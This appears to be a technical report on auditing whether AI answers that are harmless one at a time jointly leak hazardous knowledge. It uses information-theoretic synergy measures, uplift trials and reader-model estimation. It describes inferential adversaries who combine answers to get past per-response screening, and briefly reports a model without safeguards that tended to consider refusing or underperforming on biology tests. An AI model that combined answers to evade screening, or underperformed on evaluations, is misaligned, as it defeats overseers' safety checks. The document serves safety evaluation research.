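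Rauh and colleagues discovered a second conflict, and Matthias and colleagues strengthened the result. Many people would require that two independent answers share no information about a target consisting of exactly those two answers. Williams and Beer's definition fails this requirement in the case of the outdoors and the north bank. With three or more answers, no definition can meet it while also avoiding negative parts and ignoring labels.

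Suppose three answers state whether the cake crosses, where it starts and where the party is, and the target is all three facts. Any two of the facts determine the third, so the target has only 2 bits of uncertainty, while each answer gives 1 bit about it. If no part is negative, some of the answers must overlap, because three separate bits would exceed the 2 available. But any two of the answers are independent and together are equivalent to the whole target, so under the requirement no two of them share any information, and some part must therefore be negative.

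In *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) use the same example to blame the assumption that the parts should add up to the total. They construct a different addition rule that works for three variables. They also show that no such rule can work for four or more variables, because two systems can have identical parts but different mutual information.

In these cake examples, the target includes the content of the answers. The problem may never arise in an audit with one narrow target, but it could with a target such as "all the steps of this procedure", because some of the answers may be steps. Anyone who quotes a decomposition in a report should therefore name the definition and say how the auditor divided the target.

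### Limits on synergy

An auditor can bound the synergy of two answers without choosing a definition. If no part is negative, redundancy lies between zero and the smaller of the answers' separate figures. Synergy equals whole-minus-sum plus redundancy, so it is at least whole-minus-sum (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the joint information minus the larger separate figure.

For logical AND, where the party is on Saturday only if Maya's brother and best friend are both free, the limits on synergy are 0.189 and 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. For the answers about the outdoors and the north bank, the limits are 0 and 1 bit, which are too far apart to help. Maya's two longer answers, which mix repetition with the cake remarks, have the same limits, and their actual synergy is 1 bit.

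Griffith and Koch reach a similar conclusion by comparing measures. The whole-minus-sum measure underestimates synergy because it also subtracts redundancy. The maximum-based measure, which follows from Williams and Beer's definition, overestimates synergy. For each value of the target, it takes the information from the most informative single answer. It then averages over the values and subtracts the result from the joint information. If two answers each make their own contribution, it subtracts only the larger and counts the rest as synergy. For AND, whole-minus-sum gives 0.189 bits of synergy and the maximum-based measure gives 0.5.

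The underestimate gets worse as answers accumulate. If Maya hears twice that her brother is free, and once about her friend, she learns nothing from the repetition. The joint information is still 0.811 bits, but whole-minus-sum now subtracts 0.311 three times instead of twice, so it falls from 0.189 to −0.123. The maximum-based measure stays at 0.5.

Griffith and Koch also test a measure that neuroscientists have used, the information a reader loses by treating the answers as independent given the target. It gives 0.104 bits for AND, which is lower than even whole-minus-sum. In one published example it is 0.0145 bits, although the answers carry only 0.0140 bits in total, so it can't be a share of the information they reveal.

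### Union information

Griffith and Koch describe synergy as the whole exceeding the union of its parts, rather than the usual "sum of its parts". *Union information* is what at least one answer supplies, with repeated information counted once. Synergy is the joint information minus the union information.

The calculation keeps the relation between each answer and the target T fixed and lets the relation between the answers vary. Among all the joint distributions that meet this condition, it finds the one in which the answers together give the least information about T. The information that remains in that distribution must come from the answers individually.

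For AND, Griffith and Koch try making the two diaries independent given whether the party is on Saturday. Both people are then free one time in three, and the party is on Saturday in three quarters of those cases. Together the diaries give 0.541 bits, so the union is at most 0.541 bits and the synergy is at least 0.811 − 0.541 = 0.270 bits. Griffith and Koch establish only that the synergy is between 0.270 and 0.5 bits.

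The union's exact value comes from a different choice, in which the two diaries always match, both people are busy half the time and free the other half, and the party is on Saturday in half of the cases where they are free. Each diary has the same relation to Saturday as before, but the second adds nothing to the first, so together they give 0.311 bits. The union can't be smaller than what one answer gives alone, so it is exactly 0.311 bits and the synergy is 0.5 bits. The maximum-based measure happens to give the correct synergy in this example.

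The union does better in the harder cases, giving 0 bits of synergy for the outdoors and the north bank and 1 bit for the two longer answers. Repeating an answer doesn't change the result. However, the auditor needs the full distribution of each answer with the target, not just a number of bits, and generally has to find the minimum numerically. The full distribution is hard to get when the answers are text. Gomes and Figueiredo define the union differently, so researchers using this approach also disagree. But they give a good reason for starting from the union. Calculating synergy as the remainder from a redundancy measure relies on a rule for adding overlaps, and that rule may not hold.

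A set of answers can have low synergy even when some of its subsets have synergy. Suppose a third answer tells Maya which bank the party is on. The two cake remarks still reveal the bank together, but the synergy of all three answers falls to zero because the third answer supplies the same bit by itself. If a screen blocks the third answer, Maya can still work out the bank from the cake remarks. Auditors should therefore score only the answers that would get through the screen.

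### Synergistic disclosure

Another definition comes from privacy research. Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz (2019), in *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy*, study how much someone can publish about a useful quantity, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack, if the published message must be statistically independent of each individual record. Rosas and colleagues turn this into a measure of synergy called *synergistic disclosure*, which is the most information about T that a message based on all the answers can carry while revealing nothing about any single answer.

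For AND, the best message is whether the two diaries match, which reveals nothing about either diary on its own. If they don't match, the party can't be on Saturday. If they do, there is a one-half chance that it can. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so the message gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. This differs from the earlier synergy figures for AND because it measures a different quantity.

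The auditor can make the condition stricter and forbid the message from revealing anything about any pair. Comparing the amounts that survive each condition separates the four cases from the start of this section:

| Case | No condition | Nothing about any answer | Nothing about any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or with a paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 0 |
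| Separate facts | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Rosas and colleagues call the differences between neighbouring columns the backbone of their decomposition. There are only as many differences as answers, none is negative, and they add up to the joint information. The auditor can compute each amount with standard linear programming. Whole-minus-best-pair is always at least as large as the figure in the last column, so the auditor can skip the calculation if whole-minus-best-pair is zero.

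But disclosure also counts accumulation. For the outdoors and the north bank, a messenger can say "either outdoors in the north or indoors in the south". This reveals 1 bit about the venue, but not whether it is outdoors or which bank it is on. The same message gives the cake remarks and the coat 1 bit in the last column. The effect grows with the number of answers. If a target consists of 20 independent bits and each answer states one of them, a messenger can say which neighbouring bits match. That gives 19 bits about the target and nothing about any single answer, although no answers interact. Rosas and colleagues interpret such figures as the answers' capacity for synergy, which is reasonable, but an auditor usually wants to know something else.

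### Choosing a measure

Riedl and Rosas conclude that no decomposition is best in all cases, and that the choice should depend on the problem and the data. For larger sets, they list four ways to avoid the full calculation: calculating only the parts of interest, using a reduced decomposition such as the backbone, decomposing small subsets such as all trios and combining the results, or using a single summary figure. The best-known summary figure is *O-information*, which measures the net balance of synergy and redundancy in a set of variables. Because it doesn't separate the two, they can cancel, as they do in two-answer interaction information.

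The joint information and whole-minus-best-pair are probably the right measures to start with in most audits of trios, because neither relies on a disputed definition and their errors are easy to describe. The other measures are useful for narrower questions.

| Question | Measure | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the answers reveal together? | Joint information | Does not show whether one answer alone is responsible |
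| Would adding up the single-answer figures underestimate the leak? | Whole-minus-sum | Falls when answers repeat each other, so a negative value can hide synergy |
| Does the trio reveal more than any pair? | Whole-minus-best-pair | Also positive for plain accumulation |
| How much does no single answer supply? | Joint information minus union information | Needs full distributions and a numerical search; definitions of the union differ |
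| What is the most that the synergy could be? | Maximum-based measure | Counts separate contributions as synergy |
| How much can a message reveal without revealing any answer, or any pair? | Synergistic disclosure | Counts accumulation, and more of it as the set grows |
| Which answers supply which information? | Partial information decomposition | Depends on the definition of redundancy; 18 parts for three answers and 166 for four |
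| Does synergy or redundancy prevail in a large set? | O-information | Gives only the balance, so the two can cancel |
| Is there synergy among three answers? | Not three-answer interaction information | Scores +1 for both parity and three copies |

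## Choosing the dangerous target and the scale of help

Maya's party is a convenient example because we start out knowing the possible venues, their probabilities, and what Maya already knows. In a real audit, somebody has to choose the target T, decide who reads the answers, and specify what the probabilities in the formulas refer to. These choices can change the score of the same texts from zero to several bits.

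### The inferential adversary

Glukhov and colleagues have worked out one set of choices in detail. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a particular forbidden text, and either gets it or doesn't. An *inferential adversary* wants to know the answer to a dangerous question, and doesn't care whether any single text is forbidden. This attacker starts with some belief about the answer, chooses questions to ask the model, and ends with a different belief, so success is a matter of degree.

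Glukhov and colleagues measure the attacker's success by *impermissible information leakage*:

p(after) × log₂[p(after)/p(before)]

Here p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities that the reader gives to the harmful answer before and after the exchange. If several answers would be harmful, the auditor adds up the expression for each.

Multiplying the logarithm by p(after) accounts for how likely the reader now thinks the harmful answer is, whereas the logarithm alone, though simpler, measures only the ratio. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 both multiply the probability by nine, so the logarithm is 3.17 bits for each. But the first reader is now nearly sure of the harmful answer, while the second still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by p(after) gives 2.85 bits for the first and 0.03 for the second.

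Glukhov and colleagues also reject plain mutual information, because it counts every change of belief, including changes towards a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant misleads Maya into being certain that the party is at the bowling alley. Summed over all four venues, the expression gives 2 bits, the same as if she had learned the truth. But her probability for the rose garden has fallen from a quarter to zero, so the leakage is zero.

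The leakage formula can give a higher score to a reader who is much less likely to be right. A reader who goes from 0.001 to 0.5 scores 4.48 bits, more than one who goes from 0.1 to 0.9. The formula also breaks the chain rule. "You'll be outdoors" and "It's on the north bank" each raise the probability of the rose garden from a quarter to a half, which is 0.5 bits of leakage. Together they raise it to 1, which is 2 bits. Whole-minus-sum is therefore +1 bit, even though the pair has no synergy. An auditor can use leakage to rank combinations by how much they reveal, but should calculate interaction information separately and report the raw probabilities with both.

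### Listed options or an open task

Glukhov and colleagues took their targets from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Listed options allow an exact calculation, because the reader's probabilities must add up to 1 over a short list. But with four options, the reader can never gain more than 2 bits of information about the right answer, however obscure the fact is. The list also helps the reader, who may recognise a right answer they could not have come up with. Some of Zhang and colleagues' tests reduce both problems by asking for every correct statement in a longer list. Ten statements allow 1,024 combinations of true and false, so the limit rises to 10 bits and lucky guesses are rare.

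An open task, such as writing a plan or a working program, is closer to what a malicious person would have to do. But nobody can list every possible plan, so the entropy of T has no clear value, and the auditor usually has to use a success rate or a grade instead. Gupta and colleagues fixed their grading rules in advance. They divided each task into stages, and experts rated each stage's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing whether the writer had used the model. A difference counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scale's range. It also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise their earlier plans.

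Researchers can't ask people to carry out a dangerous task, so they need a harmless substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute only if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.25. This threshold is low, since nearly three quarters of the variation may be unexplained.

Listed options are probably better for the search, where an auditor may have to score thousands of combinations. The auditor can then use the open task as a final check on the few that look dangerous.

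### Harms nobody listed

An audit scores only the harms on its list of targets, so a clean result doesn't rule out others. This is a particular problem with synergy, because an auditor can't tell from answers that look harmless alone what they would reveal together. The auditor also can't drop the target and look only for links between answers, since a shared stock phrase creates a link too.

Developers face the same difficulty when they test whole models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can develop new prediction methods in computational biology. OpenAI treats this creativity as a proxy for the ability to open threatening lines of research that are "hard to anticipate". A high score would be a warning about the model, but an auditor couldn't use it to decide which answers to withhold.

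An auditor can at least estimate how much a list of targets misses. Two teams could write lists independently, and the auditor could run an audit using only the first team's list, then check what share of the combinations that leak the second team's targets it flagged. If the share is small, there are probably many more targets that neither team thought of.

### Who reads the answers

How much a reader learns from an answer depends on what they already know, so the worst case is often a reader who has enough background to connect the answers but doesn't know the target.

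Evidence is mixed on whether people with more expertise get more help from a model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same new model, describes the model and its tests. In the chemistry tests, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. In another exercise, six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist produced better plans than any of the three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Six pairs are too few to settle the question, but an auditor shouldn't assume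 that only experts can use advanced answers.

Language models are often better readers than people. On a test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 0.253 with the help of models, while the best model working alone scored 0.492. The novices missed much of the available help, so an audit that used only novices would underestimate the leak. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the novices with models scored higher (0.278) than the best model alone (0.211).

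A weak model may fail to combine answers that a stronger one would connect. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, the average leakage on biology questions was 0.95 with one small model as the adversary and 0.59 with another, although part of the difference may come from the questions each model asked. A reader model may also refuse the task, and an auditor who scored the refusal as a failure would conclude that the answers leak nothing. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic observed that a version of Claude Mythos 5 without them still tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. An auditor should therefore use several strong reader models, count refusals separately, and report the highest and average scores.

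### Where the probabilities come from

Mutual information is an average over the possible values of T. Maya's party could be at any of four venues, but a fact of chemistry is the same in every conversation. If an auditor estimates mutual information by counting how often each value of T occurs in a thousand answers about that fact, the result is zero, however much a reader would learn from the answers.

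One solution is to plant secrets. The auditor draws a new value of T at random for each trial, gives it to the model, and collects the answers. The probabilities are then real frequencies, and all the measures apply as defined. The results show how the model handles planted secrets, which may differ from how it handles what it learned in training.

The other solution is to keep T fixed and use the reader's uncertainty about it. The probabilities are then degrees of belief, and the score measures how particular texts changed a particular reader's beliefs. A model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so Glukhov and colleagues also define expected leakage, which averages the reader's change of belief over the answers the model might have given.

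People are often overconfident. When Zhang and colleagues' participants said they were 100% sure, they scored only about 0.45 on average with models and 0.35 without. An audit based on stated confidence would have treated these participants as having no uncertainty. The auditor should therefore check a reader's probabilities against how often the reader is right, and do the same when the probabilities come from a language model.

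### The baseline

To measure uplift, the auditor has to give the reader the baseline resources first. If W stands for all of them, the interaction information of two answers becomes

I(T;A,B|W) − I(T;A|W) − I(T;B|W).

The baseline can change the type of leak as well as its size. Suppose the cake shop's website lists an address on the north bank. The remark about the river then gives Maya 1 bit by itself, and the remark about the shop gives none. The two answers still reveal 1 bit together, but their interaction information falls from 1 bit to 0.

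One of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests how much a single document can matter. For a long virology task, all participants received the published paper the task was based on. The group with models scored 0.534 and the group without scored 0.582, though the group with models did better on the other seven benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed most of the advantage of having models, but they also report that part of the instructions was accidentally missing from this test.

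The baseline now has to include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which their developers can't withdraw. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test with one question about a routine laboratory method. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The molecular biologist who wrote the question gave 85% to the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to the answer from Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5's refusal therefore didn't keep the information from this user, though one question and one marker can't establish which model is better.

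Suppose 10% of people can complete a task with only the web, 40% with the web and an open-weight model, and 50% with the web and a developer's own model. The uplift ratio is 5 against the web alone and 1.25 against the web and the open-weight model. The second ratio shows how much the developer could prevent by withholding its answers. The control groups in the trials by Zhang, Gupta, Hong and colleagues had no language models, so the trials measured the uplift from AI as a whole, which may be much larger than the uplift from one developer's answers.

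If the baseline is updated to match the best free models, however, each developer may report a small uplift for its new model while the total help available grows every year. Anthropic avoids this in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline is better for tracking overall risk, but a current one is better for deciding whether to withhold an answer, so an auditor who can measure uplift against both should report both results.

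### The same answers on two scales

Whether answers interact also depends on how the auditor measures help. Suppose T consists of three independent bits, such as the bank, the roof and the day of Maya's party, and each of three answers gives one of them. The table compares how many bits she has learned with her chance of guessing the venue and day correctly on the first try.

| Answers Maya has | Bits learned | Chance of guessing T |
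|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/8 |
| Any one | 1 | 1/4 |
| Any two | 2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

The bits simply add up, so all the interactions are zero. The chances don't. For any two answers, the interaction is

1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/8 = 1/8.

The final term is there because Maya already had a one-in-eight chance with no answers, and the two subtractions remove it once too often. For all three answers, the interaction is

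1 − 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

The contrast is greater when each part is harder to guess. Suppose a bicycle lock has three dials of ten digits, and three answers each reveal one digit. Each answer gives 3.32 bits, and the interaction information is again zero. The chance of opening the lock on the first try is 0.001 with no answers, 0.01 with one, 0.1 with two and 1 with all three, so the three-way interaction in that chance is 0.729. In general, this interaction is (1 − p)³, where p is the chance of guessing one part. Answers can therefore jointly enable misuse without informational synergy, because the task needs all of them.

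The two scales give different results because each answer multiplies the chance of success, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is also multiplicative. In the party example, each answer doubles Maya's chance and all three together multiply it by eight, so the ratios show no interaction either.

The choice of scale also affects how large a reported benefit sounds. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about 3.4 times as high. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term, partly because the word doesn't specify which quantity a study estimates.

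The probability of success is a better measure of harm than bits, because the expected number of successful attempts is proportional to it. Bits are better for describing what the texts disclose and for finding leaks that screening each response separately can't detect.

### Testing all eight subsets

An auditor can measure interactions in task success directly with a *factorial test*, which tries every combination of the answers. Three answers have eight subsets: none, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. In each trial, a reader with the baseline tools receives a randomly chosen subset and attempts the task. A grader who doesn't know which subset the reader had then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Replacing the missing answers with irrelevant ones of similar length keeps the amount of text from affecting the result.

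If s is the success rate for each subset, the three-way effect is

s(ABC) − s(AB) − s(AC) − s(BC) + s(A) + s(B) + s(C) − s(none).

This measure has the same flaw as three-answer interaction information, because three copies of one sufficient answer can score as high as three answers that are all needed. The auditor should therefore report all eight success rates.

The test needs many trials because the effect combines eight separate estimates, and their errors add up. With n trials per subset, each success rate has a variance of at most 0.25/n, so the standard error of the effect is at most √(2/n). The test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 0.2, this gives n = 2 × (2.8/0.2)², or about 390 trials per subset and more than 3,100 in total. A comparison of two groups would need about 100 trials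 in each to detect a difference of the same size.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for safety studies, since missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. That would raise the number of trials to about 650 per subset. But the figure of 390 is for the worst case, in which every success rate is close to a half. If the rates were like those of the bicycle lock, about 60 trials per subset would be enough.

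A language model can attempt a short task thousands of times, starting fresh each time. A person who has seen the answers can't forget them, so each trial on the same task needs a new person. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, about a twentieth of the number required, and Gupta and colleagues had 527. Hong and colleagues estimate that even with only two groups, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. Factorial tests will therefore mostly use model readers. But 390 runs of one model on one task are evidence only about that model and task, so the auditor should repeat the test with other models and tasks.

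An auditor who only needs to know whether the trio is more useful than any pair can just compare ABC with AB, AC and BC. About 100 trials per subset would give each comparison an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2.

### Knowing and doing

Besides the two trials of novices in biology, researchers reported two more trials in 2026 that help show the gap between knowing the target and acting on it.

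| Trial | Participants and task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, biology problems at a computer | Models or internet only | Accuracy of just over 17% with models, about 5% without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory work | Models and internet, or internet only | 5.2% completed the core work with models, 6.6% without |
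| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, written plans in four weapons domains | Model or search engine | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists, a written virology protocol | 12 with the model, 6 with internet only | Significantly better protocols with the model, but none complete |

Gupta and colleagues found that good instructions from a model did not reliably lead to better plans. Depending on the domain, experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted work as showing instruction at expert level or above, yet only one domain had material uplift over a search engine. The experts estimated whether the plans would work, but nobody carried them out. Amazon, which developed the model, then added safeguards, and a repeat of the test no longer found uplift above the thresholds.

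Anthropic's protocol trial resembles the bicycle lock because any one of the 18 critical failures that graders looked for would make the whole procedure fail. Participants using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol still had two. Fixing two or three errors is progress in knowledge, but the chance of success stays at zero until the last error is gone. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

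In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found signs of a modest benefit despite the null result. In the group with models, 68.8% of people completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the group without, a difference just short of significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold improvement in success on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

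Besides manual skill, choosing materials and a method was also an obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that began with these choices, which they could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), which would make laboratory work less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested.

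The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Part of the apparent gap between knowing and doing was therefore a gap in knowledge, which newer models have probably narrowed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that laboratory inexperience is weak protection because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills.

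Even for a laboratory project, an auditor can make the target a single stage that depends on text, such as choosing materials, and have a model reader attempt it hundreds of times.

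## Estimating joint information from text

The worked examples so far started from known probabilities. With real answers, nobody can list every text a model might write and how likely each one is. An auditor can instead show a reader model different subsets of the answers and record the probability it assigns to the correct target each time.

### The procedure

For three answers and a target with listed options, the auditor would:

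1. Write a question about the target, list the options, and add whatever baseline material the reader would have anyway.
2. Put the question to the reader with each of the eight subsets of the answers, from none to all three.
3. For each subset S, record p(S), the probability that the reader gives to the correct option.
4. Convert it to bits with i(S) = log₂[p(S)/p(none)].
5. Use these values in place of the mutual informations in the formulas for whole-minus-sum, whole-minus-best-pair and so on.
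6. Repeat with the answers in other orders and the question in other words.
7. Repeat with control answers, such as shuffled ones, that should show no synergy.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If the developer exposes these probabilities, the auditor can use them to find the probability of each answer option. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) did this for 26 models answering multiple-choice questions about images. They scored the text of each option, adjusted the scores for length, and rescaled them to add up to 1.

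Rescaling can make a model look more confident in an option than it is. Suppose a model gives the rose garden a probability of 3%, each of the other three venues 1%, and something else, such as a refusal, the remaining 94%. After rescaling, the rose garden has 50%, which looks like 1 bit of information. Xiu and colleagues therefore treated all the options as equally likely whenever their total score before rescaling fell below a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. An auditor should do the same and count these cases separately, since many may be refusals.

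If the developer doesn't expose probabilities, the auditor can ask the same question 100 times and count how often each option appears. An option that never appears would get an estimated probability of zero and an information value of minus infinity, so the auditor has to choose a minimum probability, such as one in 100, and report it.

Each pair of answers has two orders and the trio has six, so one wording of the question takes 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16 prompts, and five wordings take 80. A real reader can rearrange the answers, so the score for the best order is more relevant than the average across orders. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The auditor can avoid this by using half of the runs to choose the order and the other half to measure its score.

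### The party audit

Suppose a circular bus route stops at the museum café, the bowling alley, the rose garden and the boating lake, in that order, and then returns to the café. In three separate conversations, Maya gets these answers:

- A: "The party is one stop on from where Tom had his birthday."
- B: "Tom's birthday was two stops on from where the rowing club last met."
- C: "The rowing club last met at the boating lake."

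Two stops on from the lake is the bowling alley, and one stop further is the rose garden. Any two of the answers leave all four venues possible, so a perfect reader would get nothing from a pair and 2 bits from the trio. A real reader model might give these figures, which are invented for the example:

| Answers shown | Probability of the rose garden | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 |
| A | 0.27 | 0.11 |
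| B | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| B and C | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| A, B and C | 0.92 | 1.88 |

The three-way interaction is 1.88 − 0.49 − 0.26 − 0.16 + 0.11 + 0.06 + 0, or about 1.14 bits. Three copies of one revealing answer could also give a positive value, but the table rules that out because no single answer gives more than 0.11 bits. Whole-minus-sum is 1.71 bits, and whole-minus-best-pair is 1.88 − 0.49, or about 1.39 bits.

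Whole-minus-best-pair has a practical advantage here because p(none), the reader's starting probability, cancels out and leaves log₂(0.92/0.35). The other two scores depend on p(none). If it had been 0.125 instead of 0.25 and the other seven probabilities had stayed the same, the three-way interaction would be 1 bit higher and whole-minus-sum 2 bits lower.

### One case and the average

These values are for one venue and one set of texts, whereas mutual information is an average. For example, answers A and B don't locate the party, but the reader's value for them is 0.35, perhaps because it correctly guessed that a rowing club meets at the lake. If the club had met at the café, the same guess would have lowered the probability of the correct venue, and i(AB) would have been negative.

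A negative value in a single case is a valid result. It means the model would have predicted better without the text, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains for a similar measure.

The auditor estimates the average by planting a new venue, new numbers of stops and a new meeting place in each trial, then averaging each of the eight values of i(S) over the trials. It's best to pick the most informative pair after averaging, because the best pair in each trial will often be the one with a lucky guess. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits across trials, about 225 trials give a standard error of 0.1 bits.

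An auditor who planted the secrets knows their true starting probabilities and can use them in place of p(none). Apart from random error, each average of i(S) is then a lower bound on the true mutual information, because a reader whose probabilities differ from the correct ones loses bits on average.

However, the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true difference. The estimate of whole-minus-best-pair will be too high if the reader uses what the trio reveals but misses what the pairs reveal, and too low if the reader can't combine all three answers.

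### A test on real text

The closest published test of this procedure is *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026). Its method, *semantic partial information decomposition*, uses a language model to measure how much two texts help to predict a third. The test used 325 claims from student essays, each with exactly two supporting premises. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, calculated the probability of each claim's wording with neither premise, with each one alone, and with both. The paper then divides the results by the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) in the claim.

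On average, one premise gave 0.84 bits per token, the other gave 0.82, and the two together gave 1.34. Goodall and colleagues split the 1.34 bits into 0.63 of redundancy, 0.32 of synergy, and about 0.2 of unique information from each premise. The interaction information, synergy minus redundancy, is therefore −0.31.

They also compared claims with two, three and four premises in a separate calculation, whose figures for two premises differ slightly from those above. All the information figures are in bits per token.

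| Premises | Claims | Joint information | Whole-minus-sum | Claims with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 1.46 | −0.34 | 32% |
| 3 | 307 | 1.71 | −0.87 | 27% |
| 4 | 159 | 1.92 | −1.41 | 24% |

The joint information rose as the sets grew, even though whole-minus-sum fell, so a lower score doesn't mean that a larger set reveals less. The score fell because premises for the same claim share a topic, and each premise reveals that topic on its own.

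Redundancy can hide synergy, as it did with the repeated news about Maya's brother. The premises for one of the essay claims, "dancing is important in every culture", have 0.88 bits of synergy and 3.76 bits of redundancy, so their interaction information is −2.88 bits.

An audit can remove much of this overlap by including the topic in the baseline. If the question is which of four venues will host Maya's party, the topic is already known, so no answer gets credit for revealing it. The essay test had no such question, so its redundancy is probably higher than it would be in an audit with listed options.

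### How the redundancy measure affects the result

Goodall and colleagues defined redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts of information that the premises give individually. Synergy then equals the joint information minus the larger amount, which is the upper limit given in the section on larger sets. Under this definition, plain accumulation counts as synergy, as in the example of the outdoors and the north bank.

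Riedl and Rosas also warn that uncorrelated sources can appear redundant under this definition, and they recommend checking any result with a measure from a different family. Goodall and colleagues tried a second measure, which counts overlap only when each premise and the pair all shift the claim's probability in the same direction. With that measure, mean synergy fell from 0.32 to 0.15.

The positive synergy shows that two premises usually predict a claim better than the more predictive premise does alone, which was true of about 81% of the claims. It has been interpreted as evidence that two premises give more information together than the sum of what they give separately. But whole-minus-sum tests exactly that, and its average was negative.

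### Shuffled and unrelated answers

As a control, Goodall and colleagues paired each claim with premises from other essays. Redundancy fell from 0.63 to 0.12, as it should, but synergy rose from 0.32 to 0.51. Interaction information was therefore about +0.39 for the unrelated premises and −0.31 for the real ones. An auditor who treated any positive score as a warning would have flagged the unrelated premises and passed the real ones.

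Goodall and colleagues explain that any two texts placed before a claim make it somewhat easier to predict, for reasons unrelated to meaning. Unrelated premises give almost no information separately, so the calculation assigns this general effect to synergy. With real premises, it assigns much of the joint information to redundancy and unique information instead. The lower synergy of the real premises therefore doesn't prove that they combine less. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a synergy figure from this method can't show by itself that two texts combine in meaning.

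Two kinds of control would help an auditor:

- **Unrelated answers.** These have a similar length and style but concern something else, such as another family's holiday. Any score they produce comes from the format of the prompt, and the auditor can subtract it.
- **Answers shuffled within a target.** The auditor takes A, B and C from three different trials that all had the rose garden as the venue. Each answer keeps its own relation to the venue, but the numbers of stops no longer fit together.

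The shuffled answers are independent given the target, so by a rule Liu and Li proved, their true whole-minus-sum can't be positive. A clearly positive estimate indicates an error in the method. The estimate may well be strongly negative, because a reader who trusts the mismatched remarks will infer the wrong venue three times in four. If the reader gives the venue it infers a probability of 0.92 and splits the rest equally among the others, the trio scores about −2 bits on average. The auditor shouldn't subtract that figure from the real score, because that would make the real answers look far more dangerous than they are.

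The estimate also depends on how the auditor withholds an answer. Goodall and colleagues removed the missing premise from the prompt. When they instead left it in place and blocked the model from attending to it, each information figure rose by more than 5 bits per token. The hidden text still changed the position of everything after it. Most of the increase cancelled out in the subtraction, but mean synergy fell from +0.32 to −0.09, and the sign changed for 59% of the claims. An auditor should either remove the answer or replace it with filler of similar length. If filler is used, the prompt with no answers should include it too.

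### Readers that disagree

The same essay claims gave very different results with three reader models. The figures are in bits per token.

| Reader | Redundancy | Synergy | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.32 | −0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.30 | 0.81 | +0.51 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.17 | 1.21 | +1.03 |

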